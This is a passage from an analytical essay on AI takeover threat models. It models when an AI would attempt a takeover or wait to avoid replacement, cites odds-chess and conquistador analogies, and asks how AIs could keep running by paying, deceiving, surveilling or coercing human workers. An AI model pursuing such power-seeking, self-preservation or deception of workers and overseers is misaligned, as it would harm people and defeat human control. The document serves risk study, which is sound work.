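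These considerations matter much less when success is nearly certain. Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" when an attempt would very probably succeed and "non-easy" when it has a real chance but could well fail. A person might get away with robbing the local drugstore, but the risk of getting caught is a good reason not to try. An AI with a 99% chance of success can ignore failure unless failure would be extraordinarily bad. With an F of 0, it would make an attempt even if its N were 98. If it also had many ways to take over, it could probably find one that avoided whatever it disliked doing. The classic arguments about superintelligence assume a decisive strategic advantage of roughly this kind, which makes the AI's exact motives seem unimportant.

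Easy power-seeking requires far more capability than even odds do. Under the linear rule, an AI side with 1% of the world's resources needs a q of 99 for even odds of winning and about 9,800 for a 99% chance. A system could therefore spend a long range of capability in which it might win but would be taking a serious risk. Within that range, how much it wanted power, how much it feared failure and how content it was would all affect whether it tried to take over.

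The choice also changes when several AI systems want different things, because they would have to share what they won. Suppose two systems each hold 3% of the world's resources, with a q of 10 and the linear rule. Each has a 24% chance of winning alone against everyone else. Together they have a 39% chance, but if they split the prize equally, each can expect only about 19% of it on average, compared with 24% from acting alone. Under a square-law version of the formula, pooling their resources would roughly quadruple their odds, though only to about a 4% chance, and an alliance would be worth about twice as much to each as a solo attempt. Copies of one system with the same goals would not need to divide the prize, so they would have more reason to cooperate under either rule.

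### Waiting, or acting before it is too late

The value of not trying includes the value of trying later, so an AI system has a strong reason to wait if people keep giving it more power. Suppose it holds 2% of the world's resources now and expects to hold 10% in a year. With a q of 10 and the linear rule, an attempt would have a 17% chance of success today and a 53% chance next year. If failure and replacement are both worth nothing to the system, it should wait as long as it has at least a 32% chance of still being in place next year.

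If the system's chance of surviving the year were only 20%, waiting would be worth about 11 points and an immediate attempt would be worth 17, so it would act now even though it would probably fail. If replacement were worth 20 points to the system instead of nothing, perhaps because its successor would share some of its goals, waiting would be worth about 27 points and the system would hold back.

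All this requires an AI that cares about results at least a year away. Carlsmith notes that a system with only ten minutes to finish a programming task has no time to benefit from stealing computing power, even if having more would help in principle. A system with such short-term goals would neither wait for a better opportunity nor rush to act before it was replaced.

Kaj Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs" describes what could happen if many systems were in a hurry. Many developers build AI systems whose goals conflict with human values. None of the systems is enormously capable, but each suspects that another one might be. Each therefore turns against people despite a poor chance of success, because it thinks it would be even less likely to achieve its goals if it did nothing. Some may want only enough independence to protect themselves from a stronger AI, rather than to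 rule the world. People eventually contain the systems, but only after catastrophic damage.

Competition can have the same effect on much stronger systems. Sotala considers two AI systems that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first, so each should act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In the formula, an AI that expects a rival to win soon has a low N and will accept low odds.

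The formula uses the AI's own estimate of its chances, which could be wrong. An overconfident system would act below its attempt threshold, and one that suspected a trap might not act when it could have won. A failed attempt might give people a useful warning, but it could also do enormous harm. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for the ability to cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people, which takes less power than ruling the world. A society full of AI systems that expected to be replaced soon could therefore suffer such a catastrophe after delegating far less power than any of them would need to be likely to take over.

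## Evidence on how far skill makes up for a weak starting position

Nobody has measured how much more an AI system would achieve than people with the same resources, or how fast it could gain more resources, but both have rough counterparts outside AI. People have played more than a million games of chess against a program that starts with pieces missing. Neither side can recruit help, so the results show how far skill alone makes up for the missing pieces. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are more informative about gaining resources, because a few hundred men began them and gathered allies on the way.

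### Chess with missing pieces

When chess players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can give odds by starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. Ratings show how much skill the missing piece offsets. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in ordinary games. International masters are usually rated about 2400, and grandmasters 2500 or more.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, described playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with Stockfish starting with fewer pieces. titotal's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, which implies that titotal had a one-in-1.3-million chance of winning an even game. With an extra queen, titotal lost one game in ten. With two extra bishops, titotal won about half of the few games played. titotal won one of about fifty games with an extra rook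 and none with an extra knight.

The rook helped less than the two bishops, although the usual count puts them close, at five points and six. A rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. People might likewise get little from an advantage they could not use in time, such as an army that takes weeks to mobilise.

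Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing an advanced AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and thought the details hardly mattered because the amateur would lose. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can win. This is a good answer to the idea that greater skill always wins, but the chess engine Stockfish was a poor test of how large the advantage has to be. It assumes its opponent will reply well when it chooses moves, so it doesn't set the traps that would catch a weak player.

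### A program trained to play from behind

Leela Chess Zero, a free program that judges positions with a neural network, now has versions built for odds games, in which it starts without some of its pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the ordinary networks played much worse the more pieces they were missing, and sometimes seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board.

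The chess program Leela did far better at a material disadvantage when it used a network trained for such games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches in which Leela started without a knight. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara won six games against an ordinary network, lost two and drew two. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, won one game against the specialised network, lost six and drew seven. At the one speed of play for which both results are known, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%, a shift of about 430 rating points, though this is based on only 16 games. Leela was still improving a year later. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a larger network for games started without a queen added about 50 points in tests against other programs.

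This training may not have made Leela better at ordinary chess. An AI system might similarly become much better at winning from a weak position without improving at much else. The delegation threshold would then fall while most measures of the system's capability stayed the same.

The most careful test took place at a Jerusalem chess club in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed (a few minutes per game) on a home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Most of these players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often underrated. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, also played without a rook,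 Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

The table gives estimates of the FIDE (International Chess Federation) rating a person would need to score 50% against Leela.

| What Leela starts without | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | About 2600 | No estimate |
| A rook | About 2400 | About 2900 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | No estimate | About 2580 |
| A queen | No estimate | Close to 2400 |

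Hardly anyone has a rating of 2900. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost to the chess engine Leela in blitz by 14 to 2 when it was missing a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it was missing a rook (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He drew a match in bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz, when Leela was missing its queen. Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the odds versions of Leela.

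titotal's easy wins with an extra queen therefore say little about what a program built for the task can do. Even in slow games, Leela without its queen performed at about 2000 on online ratings, while titotal's own online rating was 1600 in slower games and 1200 in blitz.

### Thinking time and simple positions

People do much better against Leela when they have time to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, a difference of about 600 points. The Leela Chess Zero project notes that people's play usually improves by about 500 points between the two speeds, so only about 100 points of the difference seem to come from playing at odds. The blitz and slow games also involved different players.

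In a takeover, the AI side would have more control over the pace than Leela has, since nobody would set a clock for both sides. It could also choose when to start. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* estimates that, in blitz at queen odds, a human needs an online rating of 2767 to break even when Leela moves first and 2607 when the human does, so moving first was worth 160 rating points.

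People beat Leela mostly by simplifying the game. The five winners in Jerusalem traded pieces to reach endgames they knew how to win, and titotal did the same against Stockfish. An amateur with an extra queen starts with 39 points of pieces and pawns against 30. Once both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, so the lead has grown from 30% to 50% and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Leela avoids such trades for the same reason. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

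Winning still required very accurate play. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by a computer check of their moves, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

Something like an exchange might be possible in a conflict with AI systems if a government shut down computer networks that both sides were using. People would lose a great deal, but the AI systems might lose nearly everything, and they would have fewer ways to surprise people. This would work only if people could still run hospitals and power stations without those networks, so it would be a poor option for a society that had delegated most of that work to AI.

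Practice can help people too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a March 2026 contest in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 blitz games at the slowest speed allowed, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Xiong had lost more games than he won on his first day, and thought earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped. People facing a takeover attempt might have no such practice and only one chance to win.

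### What the chess results leave out

The online games are a biased sample because people choose whether to play, which handicap to take and when to stop. One user played more than a thousand games with Leela missing its queen and both rooks, enough to distort the results for everyone with a similar rating. Leela also tends to accept an early draw when it is far behind. Weaker players take the draw and stronger ones play on, so its measured strength depends on who its opponents are.

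Slow games are the most relevant to a careful defence, but there are few trustworthy ones. In Kaufman's forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), a chess programmer objected that blitz proves little because people make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman answered that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a player rated 2200 in a slow game. He added that few titled players will play long games for small prizes, and that the longer a game lasts, the harder it is to detect someone cheating with a computer.

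The handicaps are also small compared with what an escaped AI would face. By the usual point values, Leela without its queen has 43% of the material on the board. Without its queen and both rooks, one of the largest handicaps available, it has 34%. A system with one internet connection would start with a tiny fraction of 1% of the world's resources. We can't infer from chess results whether skill could make up for a gap that large.

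A player with only a king cannot win, however skilled, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. A person who made no mistakes would always win with an extra queen. Leela's success at large odds therefore depends on human error, and improving the program further would achieve little against people who made none.

Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and no piece can change sides. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but argues that an AI caught early might be much worse off than a player without a queen, since it would still need people for its electricity and servers. One reader replied that an AI able to win would not let itself be caught early. Another pointed out that good players beat strategy video games at the hardest settings, where the computer often gets extra resources. Unlike chess,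 those games include growth and hidden information, but their computer opponents are usually predictable, and players can start again as often as they like.

### Conquest by small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small AI could take over without an overwhelming technological advantage.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
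|---|---|---|---|
| Starting force | About 500 men in 1519 | 168 men in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Opponent | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The Inca empire, which was larger | Ports and empires around the Indian Ocean |
| Epidemic or civil war | Smallpox during the campaign | Both, before Pizarro arrived | Neither |
| Result | Took the capital in 1521 | Spain fully in control by about 1572 | A chain of strategic ports by 1513 |

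Cortés and Pizarro both took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Cortés also defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added the survivors to his army. All three leaders fought other Europeans as well as their main opponents, so rivalry among attackers does not necessarily save the defenders.

Kokotajlo thinks the European invaders had better technology, but not by enough to explain the results. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors and trained them, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. An AI system might get the same advantage from intelligence instead of experience.

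If the technological advantage was large, the conquests show only that better weapons can beat greater numbers, which few people would dispute. At a later talk, published as Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, one listener suggested that Aztec weapons could hardly get through Spanish armour. Kokotajlo replied that many of the Spaniards switched to Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times. Afonso's opponents were the best equipped, and some had more cannons than he did, but he was trying to hold ports rather than rule empires.

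Historians object more strongly to the idea that the forces were small. David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards defeating the Aztecs a falsehood because it ignores tens of thousands of Mesoamerican fighters, guides and translators. Carballo draws on the historian Matthew Restall, who in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* denies that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarises Restall's view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among native peoples with their own political aims.

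Kokotajlo's figures support the historians on this point. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

The role of disease is harder to assess. Some readers of the essay thought epidemics, not the invaders' skill, had destroyed both American empires. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Even if disease had removed nine tenths of the Inca empire's strength, Pizarro's 168 men would still have faced enormous odds. But an epidemic can also kill commanders and start a fight over the succession, so losing nine tenths of its population may reduce a state's strength by much more than nine tenths. In Mexico, smallpox killed people on both sides, and it spread after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage.

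Afonso's case is the best reply to this objection because disease played no part in his success, but it is also the case least like a takeover. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by Jason Sharman, notes that before about 1800 the western European powers built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds.

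These conquests are well known because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to the chance of success. Kokotajlo denies picking convenient cases, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that small Spanish forces conquered both. This defends the choice of cases within the Americas but not the decision to leave out the rest of the world. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. If those count as failed attempts, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes among 8 to 14 expeditions, a rate of 14% to 25%. But most of the failed parties never met an empire to fight, so this rate is a poor estimate of the chance of beating one.

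### Are allies delegated power?

Cortés started with 500 men and ended with an army 160 to 400 times as large. If we measure access in soldiers, that ratio was his multiplier m, and it is in the range a superintelligence would need to take over from almost nothing.

It is less clear how much of the multiplier came from Cortés's own ability. As with permissions that an AI system gets by trickery, that depends on whether someone less capable would have received the same help. The city of Tlaxcala was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs and might have joined any strong newcomer who opposed them. To the extent that it would have, the alliance resulted from Mexican politics rather than from his ability. But winning Tlaxcala over and keeping it loyal may have taken a skilled diplomat, in which case the alliance was a result of capability.

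Besides their soldiers, Cortés and Pizarro also started with a claim to represent a powerful state, which Kokotajlo notes may have been crucial in getting rulers to receive them. An AI system that negotiated on behalf of a large company or a government would have a similar advantage, and its authority to negotiate would be delegated power even if it had no weapons or money.

The same test applies to an AI system's human allies. Suppose a general lent troops to an AI in return for help against a rival. The troops would count as acquired access if a weaker AI could not have made the deal. They would count as granted access if governments were handing command of their troops to any competent AI system.

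Winning with allies also doesn't guarantee control. The Spanish at first left many local rulers in place and governed through them, and later broke their treaties with the peoples who had fought beside them. In Peru, they took about forty years to end the resistance. An AI system that won a war with human allies would still have to become independent of them or make sure they could never turn against it.

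### How large a share a winner needs

History seems to suggest that a would-be ruler of the world doesn't need to start with a large share of it. In 1920 Adolf Hitler had a negligible share of the world's wealth, and twenty years later he ruled much of Europe and had begun a war that would kill tens of millions of people. Economic reasoning suggests instead that a project could defeat everyone else only if it controlled a substantial part of the world's output, computing power or weapons, or grew much faster than everyone else until it did.

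The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because the economic one is about the share of power a side needs in the last battle, while the historical one is about the share it needs when it sets out. When Cortés landed, he had perhaps a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital alone. By the final assault, his coalition was roughly as large as the army defending the city, which had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors.

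Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing allies for the next. One commenter compared this to an epidemic. Once an advantage is large enough to spread, how far it spreads may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. The delegation threshold would then drop suddenly, much as it does in the model of AI agents that recruit more agents.

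Other people can stop someone's power from growing, just as precautions can stop an epidemic. Hitler gained power largely through the chancellorship of Germany, which others gave him, and lost it once enough countries had united against him. He started with a tiny share of power and still caused a catastrophe, but he never gained an advantage that other countries could not reverse.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, one of which had AI advisers. The group with advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would be in charge. The AI systems could start with very little delegated power, but their allies would have to give them a great deal more before the war ended. Those allies would have some chance to notice this and refuse, unless they were more afraid of losing the war.

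## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

AI systems that won a war with the help of human allies would still depend on people to make their chips, generate their electricity and repair their buildings. If they needed enough machines to do all this work before they could turn against people, they would need at least some minimum of delegated power, however capable they were.

Whether there is such a minimum depends on what the AI systems are trying to do. Seizing control might take only weeks, and staff could keep power stations and data centres running that long without knowing what was happening. Keeping control would take years of work, but people could go on doing that work, much as farmers went on feeding kings they vastly outnumbered. Surviving without people would require machines that could do all the work needed to keep the AI systems running.

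Even if AI systems took over without killing anyone, their dependence on human workers would matter, because workers who can cut off the electricity may be able to reverse the takeover.

### What human extinction would require

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that specialises in national security, published a study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive threat to human survival, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would prove the hypothesis wrong. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

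The researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, in which an AI overheats the planet by manufacturing powerful greenhouse gases. Nuclear war seemed the least likely to kill everyone, since even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, whom the AI would have to find to cause extinction. But the researchers could not rule out extinction through pathogens or geoengineering.

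They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The AI would need to operate without maintainers because it would have to keep hunting survivors after society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that RAND researchers thought AI was currently unlikely to cause extinction on its own, but could do great damage if people gave it enough access to critical systems and decision-making power.

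A takeover would not require human extinction, and an AI that ruled eight billion obedient people would have plenty of workers to maintain it. The difficulty of killing the last 800,000 people is therefore weak evidence that a takeover would be difficult.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected that an AI could take control first and cause extinction afterwards. Its *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* suggests that the AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason. The AI would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control. The argument is a good reason to study control separately from extinction, but it assumes that the AI's control would last, which is less certain while the AI depends on human workers.

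### Milestones on the way to self-sufficiency

In an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to maintain their power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres for the chips. Cotra thinks AI systems would need this ability before they killed the last person, or they would die out too. However, Cotra finds it plausible that they could take over and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks.

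*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) divides the path to AI self-sufficiency into stages, defined by what would happen to a sector of the economy if all its human workers, or all its AI systems, disappeared.

| Milestone | What it means for a sector |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines could still produce something, however little |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing all the people |
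| Supremacy | The sector would produce more if the people left |

Farming, for example, has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow but would produce nothing without people to operate them. Computer chess has passed supremacy, because a human partner only slows the program down.

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI, including chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy, and expected research supremacy within about a year of research parity. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median dates for parity as early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. It also gives late 2034 for a milestone that is similar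 to production parity but also requires AI able to win wars.

The dates for research may already be outdated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded in November that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Production could follow quickly. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra thinks physical work could be automated within a year or two after AI outperforms the best experts at every task they can do remotely.

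None of the research milestones would remove the floor, because an AI that needed no human researchers would still stop running without electricity. Production adequacy is the earliest milestone that could remove it, but it might not be enough. Suppose a fifth of the AI systems' chips and robots wore out each year, and the systems could replace only a quarter of those losses without human help. The stock would shrink by 15% a year, and after ten years only about a fifth would be left. To survive, the AI systems would have to replace their equipment at least as fast as it wore out. That would require more than bare adequacy, but they may reach that point well before supremacy.

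The most likely way to reach production adequacy is for companies to put AI systems and robots to work in mines, chip factories and power stations. By then people would have delegated an enormous amount of physical power, so the AI systems would have met the physical requirement rather than removed it. On the chart of capability against delegation, the world would have moved up to the line without lowering it.

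Greater capability would reduce the delegated power an AI needs only if an AI with few machines could build the rest. More capable systems might need fewer machines to start with. In the discussion under *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author argues that AI with skills well within the human range could run industry and armies if it had lots of robots, while an AI with fewer robots would need radically new technology. The author calls these views unstable because people have done little serious analysis of the subject.

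### How many robots exist, and what they can do

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast annual production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for annual production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
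| Wheeled | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drone | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so most go to researchers or to companies that want publicity. In November 2026 the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (summarised in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). To keep AI systems running without people, robots would also need to do much harder jobs, such as repairing chip factories.

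In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra suspects their software is a bigger obstacle than their bodies, so better AI could make existing designs far more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have a fine sense of touch that robots lack, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. Lee also points to delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and are still uncommon, although they needed no major technical breakthrough.

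Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the missing parts by experiment. Lee's example is therefore strong if the workers disappear before AI has worked in chip factories, but much weaker if AI has already spent years running the machines alongside them.

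Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of one within twenty. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

### How fast robots could multiply

Denain and Rivière asked how much robot production could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoid robots, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly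 5 to 10 million.

Those figures assume that people run the factories. Once robots can build robots, the economy could use its output to produce even more, a process researchers call an *industrial explosion*. Using data on American industry, Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, explains that the estimate comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others to make its own products.

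To see how such an estimate works, suppose labour is free and the economy uses everything it makes to build more machines. If $100 of machines could produce new machines at a rate of $70 a year after replacing worn-out ones, and each new machine started work at once, the stock would double in about a year. Real economies grow far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what they produce and nobody can manufacture more workers. Binder finds roughly annual doubling even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and does not think scarce raw materials would stop it.

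This makes it possible to estimate how long AI systems would depend on people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people do the work that keeps AI running, and Lee agrees. Suppose AI systems needed 20 million robots as capable as human workers, and the number of robots doubled every year.

| Capable robots at the start | Years to reach 20 million |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 10.3 |
| 1 million | 4.3 |
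| 10 million | 1 |

The top row is too optimistic, because Binder's rate applies to an economy that is already fully automated, which 16,000 robots could not run. The robots would need human miners, drivers and engineers from the start. With that help, growth could be faster than Binder's rate. Denain and Rivière consider it clearly achievable for production to rise from 16,000 humanoids a year to between 1.5 and 3 million, which would mean doubling every eight to ten months on average. AI systems might therefore get robots sooner by letting people build them than by turning against people early.

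Twenty million may also be far too many, because that number is for sustaining the whole present AI industry. A small group of AI systems might only need to survive until it could build more. Suppose it kept 20,000 advanced chips running, about a thousandth of those that companies had bought by the end of 2025. By the earlier estimate of two copies per chip, these could run about 40,000 copies of a human-level system. The chips would need around 30 megawatts of power, which a large solar farm with batteries could supply. The group could use the world's other chips as spare parts, so it could put off making new ones, the hardest part of the supply chain, for years. Robots would still have to repair the panels, batteries and cooling, as well as one another. Nobody has shown how many robots that would take.

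### Getting people to do the work

AI systems without enough robots could also get people to work for them in the meantime, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The systems could pay, deceive or coerce the workers.

Paying and deceiving workers would require the least change. Most people who mine copper or maintain power lines do not know which data centres they help to supply, and would have no reason to stop if an AI secretly gained control of the companies that run those centres. The AI would need to keep wages paid and shops and banks open, so it could not take over in a way that wrecked the economy, such as by releasing a deadly pathogen or starting a nuclear war. It might also be hard to keep the AI's control secret for a decade, though a government that served the AI could give workers ordinary reasons for their work.

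To force people to work, an AI would have to both watch them and make them obey. A million copies of an AI could easily watch 20 million workers, since each copy would have only 20 to follow. To make them obey, the AI would need armed robots, or human soldiers and police who carried out its orders. Dictatorships show that a small group can rule a population that could easily overpower it, as long as those who would resist cannot organise and the security forces stay loyal. An AI that could read everyone's messages would be good at preventing people from organising, but it would still have to win the loyalty of the security forces or replace them.

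The work is also spread around the world. Lee notes that if the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do whatever the machines could not. An AI that controlled one country would therefore have to trade with others or conquer them.

The number of people the AI needed would make a large difference. Cotra imagines AI systems that rely on only a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. That is one in eight million of the world's population, so an AI could probably find enough volunteers. Lee expects AI to be able to direct a society this way at least a decade before robots can replace everyone, but thinks it would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. Twenty million people is one in 400, which is more like the workforce of a large country. Cotra would like researchers to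 work out how many people AI systems would need now and track how that number falls.

A smaller workforce would be easier to recruit or guard, but each worker might have more power over the AI. A few hundred engineers who were the only people able to repair a power station could stop it by agreeing not to work, whereas 20 million people would find it hard to organise a strike. The AI would be safest if it needed few people and could easily replace any of them. A large strike would also hurt the strikers, because the grid that powers data centres also pumps water and runs hospitals, and the AI might need only a small part of the grid.

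These replies show that AI systems could take over before robots did all the work, but only if they had some hold over the people who did it. How they got that hold would depend on their capability. Human-level systems would probably need granted access, meaning that people had already put them in charge of the police, the army or the big employers. A superintelligence might acquire the same influence through persuasion, blackmail or purchases. The need for human labour therefore sets a minimum for the total power that a takeover requires, but not necessarily for the amount that people have to delegate.

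It would also leave the AI systems exposed for longer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. That would be about five years before Cotra's median date for production parity. AI systems that seized control in 2027 would have very few capable robots, so they would probably have to keep millions of people at work for years. During that time, those people might still be able to stop them if enough acted together.

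## How delegation and capability drive each other

An increase in either AI capability or delegation tends to cause an increase in the other, so the two usually rise together on the chart. Companies and governments give AI systems more work as the systems improve, and some of that work makes the next systems better.

Sales figures show how quickly people adopt better AI systems. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. AI companies' revenue also pays for more computing power, so even a shop that uses AI only to answer emails helps a little to fund more capable systems.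 Adoption of a technology usually slows after a few years, so future growth depends on whether each step up in capability starts a new wave of adoption.

Delegating AI research raises capability more directly, and it can lower the delegation threshold in every other sector at once. Suppose AI systems hold 3% of the world's resources and have an effectiveness ratio, q, of 10. Under the linear rule, they would need 9.1% for even odds of taking over, and with 3% they have about a 24% chance. AI companies then hand their research over to AI. The sector is so small that the 3% hardly changes, but the research produces systems with a q of 100. Banks, armies and power companies install these systems as an update, without granting them any new permissions. The share needed for even odds then falls to 1%, and the chance of a takeover rises to 76%.

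### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company's Claude model was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is the easiest part of research to hand over, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. By Anthropic's own count in September, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026).

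METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, staffing and computing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

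In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That is about the speed-up expected if AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half and computing power kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
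2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times the original amount.

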